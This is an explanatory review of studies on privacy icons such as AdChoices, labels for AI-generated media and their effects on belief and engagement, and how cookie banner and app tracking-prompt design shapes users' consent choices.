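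Adding an icon to clear words could mislead people. When the toggle stood beside "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", 40% thought clicking it would let the site sell their data, a mistake that was much less likely when the words appeared alone. An icon may still help people find the words on a crowded page, but this experiment could not show that because the researchers had drawn an orange box around the icon and text.

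After the team shared its results, the California Attorney General's office proposed a similar toggle in February 2020. It was red, lacked the tick and the dividing line, and looked much like the on/off switch on an iPhone. Habib and colleagues tested this toggle, their own, and a variant with a larger cross on 421 people, with each design shown in red and in blue. They asked participants to say in their own words what a click would do.

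With the researchers' toggle, 21.2% of participants expected a page of choices about the sale of their data. With the Attorney General's version, only 11.9% expected this, and 28.4% wrongly thought the switch was already set to "do not sell" and that clicking it would permit sales. Only 7.3% made that mistake with the researchers' toggle. Colour made little difference in most cases, so the mistake probably came from the icon's likeness to a real switch. Someone who wants privacy and misreads the icon this way might avoid clicking it. The office withdrew its design and in December 2020 recommended the blue toggle instead.

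### How many people recognise AdChoices

Surveys of how many people recognize the AdChoices icon have given very different figures. TRUSTe, a certifier that also sold companies an AdChoices compliance service, commissioned the polling firm Harris Interactive for *Privacy and Online Behavioral Advertising* (2011). The market research firm Parks Associates gave results from August 2011 in *Are Online Users Aware of OBA practices and the Choices Available*, and asked again in 2013, according to Kaye's *Study: Consumers Don't Know What AdChoices Privacy Icon Is*. Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania presented his survey at a 2012 meeting convened by the US Commerce Department, according to MediaPost's *20% Of Web Users Notice Behavioral-Advertising Icons*.

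The Digital Advertising Alliance ran surveys through the online service SurveyMonkey in 2024 and again in February 2026. It announced the first in *Survey Finds Broad Consumer Recognition, Trust, Understanding, and Support* (2024) and published the questions and results of the second as its *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026).

| Survey | People asked | Said they had seen or recognised the icon |
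|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe, mid-2011 | 1,004 US adults | 5%; another 14% were not sure |
| Parks Associates, August 2011 | US broadband households | 19% |
| Turow, 2012 | 1,503 Americans | 20%; another 55% did not know |
| Parks Associates, 2013, in Kaye | US consumers | 6%, against 5% in 2011 |
| Habib and colleagues, 2019–20 | 280 Mechanical Turk workers | 14% |
| Digital Advertising Alliance, 2024 | 1,109 US adults | 79% |
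| Digital Advertising Alliance, 2026 | 1,003 US adults | 85% |

Parks's 19% figure for 2011 counted anyone who claimed to have seen one of the alliance's logos, while the 5% figure for the same year may have covered AdChoices alone. Kaye added that 59% of those who had noticed the icon but not clicked it did not know it offered an opt-out.

Turow thought 20% was low for an icon that appeared about a trillion times a month, but Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau said any brand marketer could envy that figure after little more than a year.

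The first question in the alliance's 2026 survey asked whether people recognised "the AdChoices icon with the blue triangle", which made it easy to recognise by giving both its name and its appearance. They could answer "a great deal" (52%), "somewhat" (33%) or not at all (15%), but could not say that they were unsure. Most people in Turow's survey were unsure, and if they had all said yes, his figure would have been 75%. The lack of an "unsure" option could therefore explain most of the gap between his 20% and the alliance's 85%, although the icon has probably also become more familiar after 14 more years of ads.

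The second question asked what the icon "most likely" does and offered three answers, again with no "don't know". Among respondents, 58% chose the correct answer, that it gives "information and choices about the types of ads you receive". The two wrong answers, that it helps people buy ads on the site and that it replaces the current ad with a new one, got 21% each, an even split that guessing would produce. If everyone who did not know picked at random, 21% would have landed on each of the three answers, so 63% of respondents were guessing and about 37% knew. That 37% may be too high, because the correct answer repeats the words "ad" and "choices" from the icon's name, but it would be too low if some of the people who chose a wrong answer were sincerely mistaken.

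PPC Land's *85% of Americans now recognize the AdChoices icon, DAA survey finds* (2026) presented the 58% as the share who correctly identified the icon's function, and noted a rise of five points since 2024. The alliance's stated margin of error, plus or minus three points, covers sampling error but not the effect of easy questions. The announcement reproduced in TechIntelPro's *DAA Survey* (2026) gives the sample as 1,103, while the survey gives it as 1,003.

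### Why honest measures diverge

Recall, recognition and understanding are different abilities. A person who has scrolled past thousands of blue triangles may sincerely recognise one when a survey names it, but be unable to describe a notice seen ten minutes earlier. The same person may also think the triangle is a play button, as several of Habib and colleagues' participants did. Habib and Cranor, in *Evaluating the Usability of Privacy Choice Mechanisms*, therefore treat awareness and comprehension as separate parts of usability.

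Prompts also affect how well people seem to understand icons. Few people said in their own words that a privacy icon led to choices, but far more agreed when researchers suggested it. Visitors to a real web page don't get a list of possible answers, so unprompted recall and people's own descriptions better indicate whether someone could find an opt-out.

People who recognise an icon may trust the advertiser more even if they don't know what the icon offers. In the alliance's 2026 survey, 78% said that seeing the icon would increase their trust in an advertiser, 20 points more than the share who picked the correct description of what it does. This question also lacked a neutral answer, so 78% is probably too high. TRUSTe's 2011 survey did include one, and 43% felt more positive about an advertiser after reading a description of the programme, while 46% said it made no difference.

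These studies cannot show what people do on an ordinary day. Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and better educated than the average American, and they earn money by paying attention to the screen. Leon and colleagues came closest to normal browsing, because participants first saw the notices without being told to look for them. Habib and colleagues used static screenshots and did not test whether people would notice an icon unaided. They tested that in a separate study for the Attorney General's office, where fewer than half of the participants could accurately recall the opt-out icon or link on a page they had just seen.

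A single session also can't show what years of exposure do. Habib and colleagues concluded from their 14% that almost a decade of AdChoices had done little for awareness, although their participants were not a representative sample. IAB Europe's *European Advertising Consumer Research Report 2016* (2016), an industry survey, found that awareness of the icon had risen for five years in a row in Great Britain, to 34%, and had reached 59% in Portugal. Both conclusions rest on comparing different groups of people at different times. To find out whether exposure teaches people what an icon means or only makes it look familiar, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and repeatedly ask them to explain the icon in their own words.

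## Experiments on what AI labels do to belief and engagement

The words "AI-generated" beside a picture are much easier to understand than the blue AdChoices triangle, but they describe how the picture was made. People who scroll past a photograph of a flood or an arrest usually want to know whether the event happened. The label doesn't answer that question, because an AI picture can illustrate a true story and a genuine photograph can mislead if its caption is false. Experimenters therefore have to find out both whether people believe the label and what they conclude from it about the claim beside the picture.

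### Two jobs for one label

In 2023 Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared wordings for AI labels in *What Label Should Be Applied to Content Produced by Generative AI?* People linked "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" to content made with AI. They took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). This work led to a distinction between process labels, which describe how someone made the content, and harm labels, which warn that it could mislead.

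Disclosing that content was made with AI is easily confused with warning people about it. *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a 2023 policy brief by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, describes AI labels as "visible content warnings" that alert users to AI media. The word "warning" suggests danger, but the use of AI is only a fact about how the content was made.

Late in 2023, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested both kinds of label in two experiments with 7,579 Americans (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Each person saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some saw no label, and others saw one in a small banner under the picture. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

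Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, the plain "AI-Generated" label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 moves the middle viewer to about the 44th percentile of people who saw no label. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned both AI and the potential to mislead lowered belief by 0.34, and neither message increased the other's effect.

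The AI label, whose wording was the closest to what the large platforms use, had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI made people less willing to share. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that the AI label may be fine for a platform that only wants to inform people, but it isn't enough for one that wants to slow the spread of fakes.

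Participants rated the AI labels most helpful for understanding how the picture was made, but they also thought the labels helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true. The words "generated using artificial intelligence" cannot do that. Inferring from the label that the content was false caused no errors in this study, because every picture was misleading. The errors it can cause appeared only in a design that included true posts.

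### Wording, size and detail

Dilrukshi Gamage and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, varying the sentiment of the wording, icon and colour, position, and amount of detail. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, all ten made participants believe that AI had generated or edited the content. Trust in the label depended on its design, but no design changed how much people engaged with the post.

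Process and harm labels lowered German Instagram users' belief in AI pictures by similar amounts. For *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan recruited 877 users in April 2025 and showed each of them 12 posts, half with AI pictures and half with news photographs of real events. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, headed "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place. "AI-generated" lowered the rating by 0.27 standard deviations and "Misleading" by 0.28. The text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the study compared a process label with a process label plus a warning.

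Size and placement also matter, because viewers have to notice a label for it to work. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they missed the banner at first glance, even though the screen held a single post. *Human or AI*, a study by the Canadian institute The Dais, found that small labels in a mock Facebook feed had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, and called them "functionally ineffective". Labels that filled the screen did best, but they interrupt the viewer, so a platform is unlikely to put one on every retouched photo.

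People who see a label may be unable to tell whether it is accurate. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Each face was labeled "Made with AI", labeled "Made by a human" or left unlabeled, and some of the labels were wrong. Brain responses were similar for real and AI-generated faces but varied with the label. The researchers concluded that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label.

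More detailed labels help people understand what AI did, but they can also exaggerate AI's role or reduce trust. The label "AI-generated" alone can suggest that a machine did everything. In *More Human or More AI*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people news articles with four kinds of disclosure, and a line of text was the least effective at conveying how journalists and AI had shared the work. A timeline showing who did what gave a clearer overview, but it made AI's part look larger than it was in articles that people had mostly written. Miotto and Helberger, two Dutch academics, told the drafters of the EU's labelling code about a separate experiment by Prajod and colleagues, in which readers preferred detailed disclosures on news articles but trusted the articles less after reading them. They urged the drafters to test icons for visibility and interpretation before anyone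 used them.

The EU tested its three optional icons: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for content partly modified with AI. People recognised the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" stood beside it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, reports in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated or Modified Content* (2026) that the tests took place in several member states and that people understood the label more easily when it stated clearly whether AI had created or modified the content. Neither summary gives the number of participants or their scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

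The direction is believable, since most of the effect in the tests of California's privacy icon also came from words. But a person who recognises an AI icon can still draw the wrong conclusion about the story it accompanies.

### When some of the posts are true

Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran the fullest test of that conclusion. They began with five online focus groups between December 2024 and February 2025, with 18 people in total from the EU and the United States.

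Most of the 18 participants had paid little attention to AI labels before. Many liked the idea, partly because labels might protect relatives who are less used to technology. Half said they would view a picture more negatively if it had an AI label. Most doubted that other users would disclose honestly, and half worried about the power of whoever decided what to label. When the moderators explained that labels can be missing or wrong, many said that seeing such mistakes would make them lose trust in the system, but overall the participants still wanted labels.

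The survey followed in April 2025, with 1,354 people, about half from the EU and half from the United States. Each judged 24 posts made to look like news on social media, six for each combination of a human-made or AI picture with a true or false claim. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. A third group saw two labeling errors in each set of six, either AI pictures without the label or human-made pictures with it. For every post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about the claim, such as whether a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham.

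The researchers had considered three ways in which labels might work. Labels could remind people that fakes exist, so that they judged every post more carefully, or they could make people look harder at the labelled posts alone. The results fit the third possibility, that people use labels as a shortcut, treating a label as a sign that the claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true.

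The table compares the control group with the two groups that saw labels. The last column gives the paper's odds ratios as approximate percentage points, for an average participant and post.

| Type of post | Effect of having labels in the feed | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | More people rejected the claim | About 3 points better |
| True claim, AI picture | Fewer people believed the claim | About 5 points worse |
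| False claim, human-made picture | Fewer people rejected the claim | About 3 points worse |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear difference | About the same |

The benefit was small. People were right about false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labeled and 82.1% of the time when it was not. The two side effects were of similar size, and together they outweighed the benefit.

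To measure this, the researchers used a score from signal detection theory, which separates skill from a general habit of answering yes or no. If *H* is the share of true claims a person accepts and *F* the share of false claims they accept, the score is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a share into its position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person with the average tendency to doubt would therefore accept about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The drop was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), so it is safer to conclude that labels did not improve people's judgement than that they made it worse.

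In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), CISPA's account of the study, Sandra Höltervennhoff offers the possible explanation that AI labels trigger scepticism in general, and people "become more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". The survey's measure of general caution was no higher in the groups that saw labels, which does not quite fit this explanation. Labels seem to have made people doubt labelled posts more and unlabelled posts less, with little increase in doubt overall.

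Wrong labels removed most of the benefit. People in the third group still relied on labels, so they were less likely to reject false claims with unlabelled AI pictures. The published odds ratios imply that this group rejected false claims with AI pictures barely more often than people who saw no labels at all, although two thirds of those pictures were correctly labelled. Participants also judged the system's reliability poorly. In the group where every label was correct, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures.

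The survey is hard to apply to a real feed. The researchers could not find enough true stories illustrated with realistic AI pictures, so they wrote true captions for pictures that had originally accompanied false ones. They also gave each type of post an equal share of the feed, and the real proportions may differ. Doubting AI pictures will be the more common error if most of those online illustrate harmless or true things, but the 3-point gain matters more if most are fakes meant to deceive. The instructions also told participants to look for false claims, which few people set out to do when they open Instagram.

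Studies of written text also find that AI labels make people doubt true statements. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made headlines seem less accurate and less worth sharing, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants assumed that AI had done the whole job, not that the headlines were false. In a study of more than 400 people in the Journal of Science Communication, as The Debrief reported, AI labels on science posts lowered trust in correct information, as in the other studies, but raised the credibility of misinformation. This second result conflicts with the other studies and needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

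### What viewers conclude from a missing label

The concern about unlabelled content is older than AI labels. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines reduced belief in those headlines but slightly increased belief in headlines without warnings, as though somebody had checked them and found nothing wrong. They called this the implied truth effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, warnings in their first experiment lowered belief in marked headlines by about 0.032 and raised belief in unmarked ones by about 0.011. Both effects were larger in a second experiment with more prominent warnings.

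The implied authenticity effect is the same tendency applied to AI labels, where people trust an unlabelled picture more because other pictures carry a label. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their study mainly to look for this effect, and they found it. People who had seen labels on some posts rated the unlabelled ones 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the direct effect of a label.

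Belief in unlabelled genuine news photographs rose by 0.024, which is an improvement, since those events really happened. For unlabelled AI pictures the increase was 0.011, too small to distinguish from zero. The study was not large enough to establish that the two increases differ, as the paper acknowledges. More worryingly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that participants became more willing to believe false claims beside unlabelled human-made pictures. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines. The effect therefore probably exists for images, is small, and may not extend to text.

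A small effect could still do harm if platforms label few AI pictures. Suppose that a platform labels a share *s* of them, that each label lowers belief in its picture by 0.091, which is the estimate for the "AI-generated" label, and that every unlabelled picture gains 0.019. Average belief in AI pictures then changes by

−0.091*s* + 0.019(1 − *s*).

This is negative, so labels help overall, as long as *s* is above about 17%. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) cites a recent audit in which platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified, so by this calculation partial labelling would still do some good. The calculation assumes that the spillover stays the same however many pictures carry a label, which nobody has tested. It also treats all fakes alike. People who want to deceive can strip out the hidden marks that platforms look for, so the unlabelled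 fakes, which gain credibility, are likely to be the more dangerous ones.

It can be reasonable to trust an unlabelled picture a little more. If a feed has 100 pictures, 20 of them made with AI, and the platform labels 18 of those 20, only 2 of the remaining 82 are AI, so a viewer is right to relax. If the platform labels only 10, then 10 of the remaining 90 are AI, or one in nine. The harm comes when the platform labels 10 and viewers assume it has labelled 18. They can't learn the true rate from experience, because nothing shows them which pictures the platform missed. Viewers treat a missing label as mildly good news, whereas in economists' models of disclosure buyers ought to treat a missing disclosure as bad news.

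Pennycook and colleagues found that marking some true headlines "Verified" removed the extra trust in unmarked headlines, because a missing mark no longer implied that anyone had checked. The equivalent for pictures would be proof that a camera took them. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" when a video's signed metadata confirms it. None of these studies tested whether such a mark removes the effect for images, and a mark that few cameras can supply might cast unfair doubt on ordinary photographs.

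### Influence that survives the warning

A label can change what people think they are looking at without reducing the content's influence on them. Clark and Lewandowsky, at the University of Bristol, examined this in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the one-minute video used in their first two experiments. It appears to show a fictional local politician, John Carter, speaking quietly over a glass of wine in a bar, as if someone had filmed him in private.

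Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement* describes an experiment in which researchers warned viewers that a video of an invented politician was a deepfake. The video still affected how viewers judged him, even when they said they believed the warning. Because the politician was invented, viewers had no prior opinion of him. This may also exaggerate the effect, since the fake video was nearly all they knew about him.

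*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar result from research published in *Communication Research*. Fabricated clips lowered support for the politicians they targeted even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not undo all the damage.

Labels also seem not to weaken arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy issues such as drug imports and the pay of college athletes, with different labels for who wrote them. Labeling the messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This is reasonable, because the quality of an argument for importing medicines doesn't depend on who wrote it. A video of a confession is different, because its force depends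 entirely on the confession having happened.

These findings suggest that visible labels have a limited effect against the most harmful fakes. In discussing their own results, Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that platforms pair labels with other measures, such as removing the worst posts or showing them to fewer people.

### What a label costs the person who discloses

Most platforms rely at least partly on creators to label their own work, so the effect of labels on creators matters as much as the effect on viewers. The working paper *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure of AI content mandatory. It also used online experiments, because other changes on TikTok at the time could have affected the before-and-after comparison. A summary of the 2025 version reports that disclosure reduced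 engagement, and attributes this mainly to weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided feeling of knowing a person one follows online. Viewers thought the creator had made less effort, and signs of effort reduced the penalty.

A later version covers more than a million TikTok posts and eight experiments, according to *Made With AI* (2026) in the marketing newsletter The Daily Carnage. The newsletter calls the result an "engagement penalty".

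This appears to contradict Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that the AI label did not change people's willingness to like or share, and Gamage and colleagues, who found no change in engagement either. Differences in setting could explain the discrepancy. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people what they would do with one misleading picture, posted by someone they had no relationship with, and stated intentions are a rough guide to what people do while scrolling. Carney and colleagues looked at real behaviour towards creators, whose appeal rests partly on personality and work. The TikTok data are the better evidence on whether disclosure reduces the attention creators get.

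The penalty also appears outside social media. LeeYouk and Karahalios report that, across 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In their own interviews, a creator of finance posts for Instagram described using AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The creator did not disclose the edits because they seemed minor, and worried that an AI label would make viewers assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Altay and Gilardi's participants did assume that headlines labeled as AI-generated were entirely the work of AI.

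Creators therefore lose something by disclosing, and they can often avoid the loss by staying silent. Suppose a label cuts a post's views by 10% and the platform catches one undisclosed post in ten. Creators then do better by staying silent unless getting caught loses them more than all the views of one post. Those who disclose anyway are likely to be the honest ones, or those whose content is obviously AI and loses little from a label. Many labels would then appear on harmless posts, where they cast doubt on true claims, and few on the posts that most need them.

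Mistaken labels create the same resentment. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after people complained that the platform had wrongly flagged their pictures. The new wording hurts creators less, probably because it gives viewers less information.

### What a single session cannot show

Nearly all these experiments lasted a few minutes. Participants knew they were in a study, had to look at each post, and often met the label for the first time. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person at most one labelled post. They found that the effect on belief persisted after a short distraction, but their design could not show whether it lasted until the next day. They also warned that earlier research on warnings suggests diminishing returns with repetition.

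With repetition, people might stop noticing the label, as they do other small fixtures on a page, and all its effects would shrink together: the drop in belief in fakes, the unfair doubt about true stories, and the extra trust in unlabelled pictures. Alternatively, people might keep noticing the label but change their minds about what it means. After a few hundred labels on recipes, pets and advertisements, "AI-generated" may come to mean something ordinary. People would then doubt true stories with AI pictures less, but a label on a fabricated arrest would also reduce belief less. People who notice the platform missing several obvious fakes might instead learn to give no weight to a missing label, which would weaken the implied authenticity effect.

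Small laboratory effects are a poor basis for choosing between these possibilities, and comparing studies does not settle the question. The plain AI label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations among Americans in October 2023 and by 0.27 among Germans in April 2025, when the public had seen much more AI content. The larger effect may not mean that labels were gaining strength, because the participants also came from different countries, looked at different pictures and answered different questions.

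An older experiment on text suggests that a label's effect may depend heavily on what people expect. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and described some as written by AI. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, this description lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Social media is now such a mixture. If people come to assume that most pictures involve AI, the label might hurt creators less, but it might also give viewers less reason to doubt a fake.

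## What users do with icons and banners in daily life

People's survey answers about privacy icons can differ greatly from their behavior in usage logs. In the advertising industry's survey of February 2026, 67% of American adults said they had clicked the AdChoices icon. Yet in records from an ad exchange, only about one American ad in 435 went to someone who had used the opt-out that the icon links to.

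### Clicking the icon and opting out

In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) used transaction records from an ad exchange, a marketplace where websites sell advertising space, to identify ads shown to users who had opted out of behavioural advertising. These users accounted for 0.23% of American ad impressions (an impression is one display of one ad). Evidence from the EU and Canada, where the industry introduced the icon later, was broadly consistent.

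TechIntelPro reported that the survey's 67% combines 23% who said they clicked the icon regularly, 28% who said they clicked occasionally and 16% who said they had clicked once or twice. The survey counts people who remember ever clicking, while the exchange counts ads shown to people whose opt-out still works.

Clicking the icon does not opt a user out. The Digital Advertising Alliance of Canada's *AdChoices FAQ* calls it "a starting point for learning more", and the user still has to find the opt-out tool and submit a choice. Sometimes the click opens a different tool. In AdExchanger's *This Is What Happened When I Tried Using AdChoices* (2023), a reporter clicked the triangle on an ad on CNN's website, and Google offered two options, "Stop seeing this ad" and "Why this ad?". The US alliance replied that this tool was not part of the AdChoices programme. Someone who picked the first option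 might believe they had opted out, and could truthfully tell a survey that they had clicked the icon, but the exchange would not count them.

The exchange data also miss people who opted out and later cleared their cookies, which usually erases the opt-out, as AdExchanger's *The State Of Opt-Outs* noted. If an opt-out lasts three months on average, about 0.08% of users must opt out each month for 0.23% to be opted out at any moment. Over five years, that adds up to 4.6% of users if nobody opts out twice.

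That is still far below the 20% of Americans who said in surveys that they had opted out through AdChoices, according to INFORMS's *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers* (2020). If people who opt out see as many ads as everyone else, lost cookies could explain the gap between 20% and 0.23% only if they had erased almost 99 in every 100 opt-outs. Many of those who said they had opted out were probably mistaken.

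Opt-out rates were higher among people who had installed a browser other than the one that came with their computer, and in older and wealthier cities. Ads shown to opted-out users brought in 52% less revenue than comparable ads. The websites and the exchange bore this loss, which was about $8.58 in ad spending per person. The businesses that display the icon therefore lose money when people use it.

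### How banner design changes the answer

A cookie banner interrupts people, so far more of them respond to it than to an icon. Four studies measured how a banner's design affects the response.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different consent notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment, and the notices worked as described. Most visitors stayed for less than ten seconds, so many who did not respond may simply have left the site.

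*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) studied 40 people in the United States, most of them students. A browser extension added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited as they browsed normally, and each person saw eight designs four times each. The researchers considered the sample a best case, because the participants were probably better informed about privacy than most people.

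*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) used a similar extension with 563 Americans for a week. The extension passed each answer on to the website where it could, so the choices had real consequences.

*I Refuse if You Let Me* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 4 million banner responses on 434 websites that used the same consent software. On 25 August 2022, the supplier added a "Reject All" button for visitors from countries under the GDPR. Refusing had previously taken more than one click. The team could compare responses before and after the change, but the logs don't include people who ignored the banner.

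| Change to the banner | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Box at the bottom left instead of a bar across the top | Utz and colleagues | 37.1% of visitors responded, against 2.9% |
| All cookie categories ticked in advance | Utz and colleagues | 83.55% of those who submitted a choice accepted everything, against 0.16% |
| "Reject all" removed from the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points |
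| "Reject all" removed from the first page | Farronato and colleagues | Refusals fell by 9.4 points, from 14% |
| One-click "Reject All" added | Jha and colleagues | Refusals of some or all cookies rose from about 3.5% to over 20% |

A notice's position mainly affects whether people respond at all. Utz and colleagues think notices at the bottom left got the most responses because they covered the text people were trying to read. Nouwens and colleagues found that a pop-up that blocked the page got the same share of acceptances as a banner that did not, but participants ignored the banner far more often.

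Pre-ticked boxes had the largest effect because very few people change a box, whether it starts ticked or empty. Utz and colleagues checked this against 3 million logs from Cookiebot, a consent software company, covering 2,000 websites. In those logs, 98.84% of users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 5.59% when they were empty, so the default largely determined the outcome. EU law does not accept a pre-ticked box as consent.

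The colour and order of the buttons mattered much less than extra clicks. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, putting "accept all" at the top or greying out the other buttons raised acceptance by less than four percentage points.

### What people leave unopened

Most people don't look past the first page of a banner. In Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked "more options" only 6.9% of the time (88 clicks). They accepted a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers.

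The rate on ordinary websites may be lower still. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) cites figures in which 68% of users ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% refused everything and 0.4% opened the settings. The source is an analysis by the web agency advance-metrics of visits to international business-to-business websites between January and June 2023, and the researchers warn that it lacks peer review. The agency's own figure for ignoring or closing is 68.9%, and about half of that group ignored the banner completely. Of those who opened the settings, 28.3% saved a customised choice, which is roughly one in 900 of all visitors.

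The agency's description of the 68.9% as withholding consent is accurate only where cookies need active consent. Its data also cover countries where websites set cookies unless the visitor objects, and ignoring the banner there leads to tracking. People visiting business suppliers' websites may also behave differently from people reading the news at home.

What users say and what they do differ most on cookie settings. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by the German firm Bitkom Research, 33% said they customised their cookie choices. In the agency's data, 1.1% of users in Germany opened the settings.

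People describe simpler choices more accurately. In ICO's *Cookies omnibus summary of findings*, a survey of 2,316 British adults by the UK's data protection regulator, 48% said they normally accepted cookies, 21% said they rejected them and 24% said it depended on the website. Farronato and colleagues' American participants behaved similarly. Shown a neutral banner in everyday browsing, 61% accepted everything and 14% refused everything, and 30.8% varied their answers between websites. Self-reports seem least reliable for actions that take effort, such as opening a menu or submitting an opt-out form.

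AI labels often put details behind a tap too. The post shows a short phrase such as "AI info", and selecting it opens an explanation or an editing history. Platforms hold the logs that would show how often viewers do this. Opening a label's details differs from adjusting cookie settings, since a viewer may be curious about a striking picture and has no banner to clear away. Even so, the banner data suggest that most people will see only the words on the label. If those words do not distinguish a retouched photograph from a wholly invented one, most viewers will probably not learn which they are seeing, even with a fuller explanation one tap away.

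### Apple's tracking prompt

Website owners choose how their banners look, but app developers have much less freedom on an iPhone. Since 2021, developers who want to track a user across other companies' apps and websites have had to request permission through an iOS prompt. Apple sets the question and the buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and the developer can add a short explanation. Users can refuse with one tap, and each app can show the prompt only once.

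Farronato and colleagues cite a consent rate of about 44% as of 2024 from AppsFlyer, a company that measures mobile advertising. Users can turn off all consent requests in their phone's settings, so a rate based only on people who saw a prompt would overstate consent.

The figures for AdChoices and Apple's prompt differ sharply, although one counts ads and the other counts answers. Both schemes let users refuse tracking for advertising. AdChoices allows tracking to continue unless the user seeks out the opt-out, whereas Apple's prompt appears automatically and the app may not track until the user agrees.

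The fixed format doesn't explain all the refusals. Farronato and colleagues point out that Apple's wording discourages sharing, and suspect that people see some phone data, such as location, as more sensitive than their web browsing. The order of the buttons probably matters little, because putting "reject all" first on a cookie banner raised refusals by only two percentage points in their experiment.

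Asking less often also saves time. Farronato and colleagues' participants spent 7.34 seconds on average on a neutral banner and visited 53 websites a week, so a banner on every site would take about six and a half minutes a week. The researchers estimated that a single choice in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best possible site-by-site banner, mostly because of the time saved. Even people who wanted different settings on different websites would gain. Most participants (62.4%) said they would prefer such a control.

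### Indifference, ignorance, fatigue or obstruction

A low opt-out rate alone doesn't show why people don't opt out of tracking. The advertising industry can conclude that they don't mind being tracked, while critics can reply that they don't know about the choice, are tired of being asked, or find refusing harder than accepting. The useful evidence therefore comes from studies that changed one condition and measured the effect.

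Users are not simply indifferent, since many more of them refuse when refusing is easier. In GDPR countries, the one-click refusal button raised refusals about sixfold. Over the same weeks, refusals stayed at about 2% in North and Latin America, where visitors did not have the button, so a general change in attitudes cannot explain the rise. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to more than two years and 20 million responses. Over 60% of users refused when it took one click, while about 90% accepted when refusing took more than one.

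Jha and colleagues infer that people mainly want to get rid of the banner. That fits the 90% but explains the 60% less well, because "Accept All" would have cleared the screen just as quickly. Many of those users probably preferred to refuse, but not enough to make an extra click.

Other people accept tracking willingly. A majority accepted all cookies on a neutral banner in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, and in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Evaluating browser based cookie settings*. However, Farronato and colleagues' participants had agreed to install software that monitored their browsing, so they may have been less worried about privacy than most Americans. Their preference for accepting was also not very strong. When the researchers hid "accept all" behind the settings menu, acceptance fell by 43 percentage points, and most of the people who gave up on accepting closed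 the banner instead.

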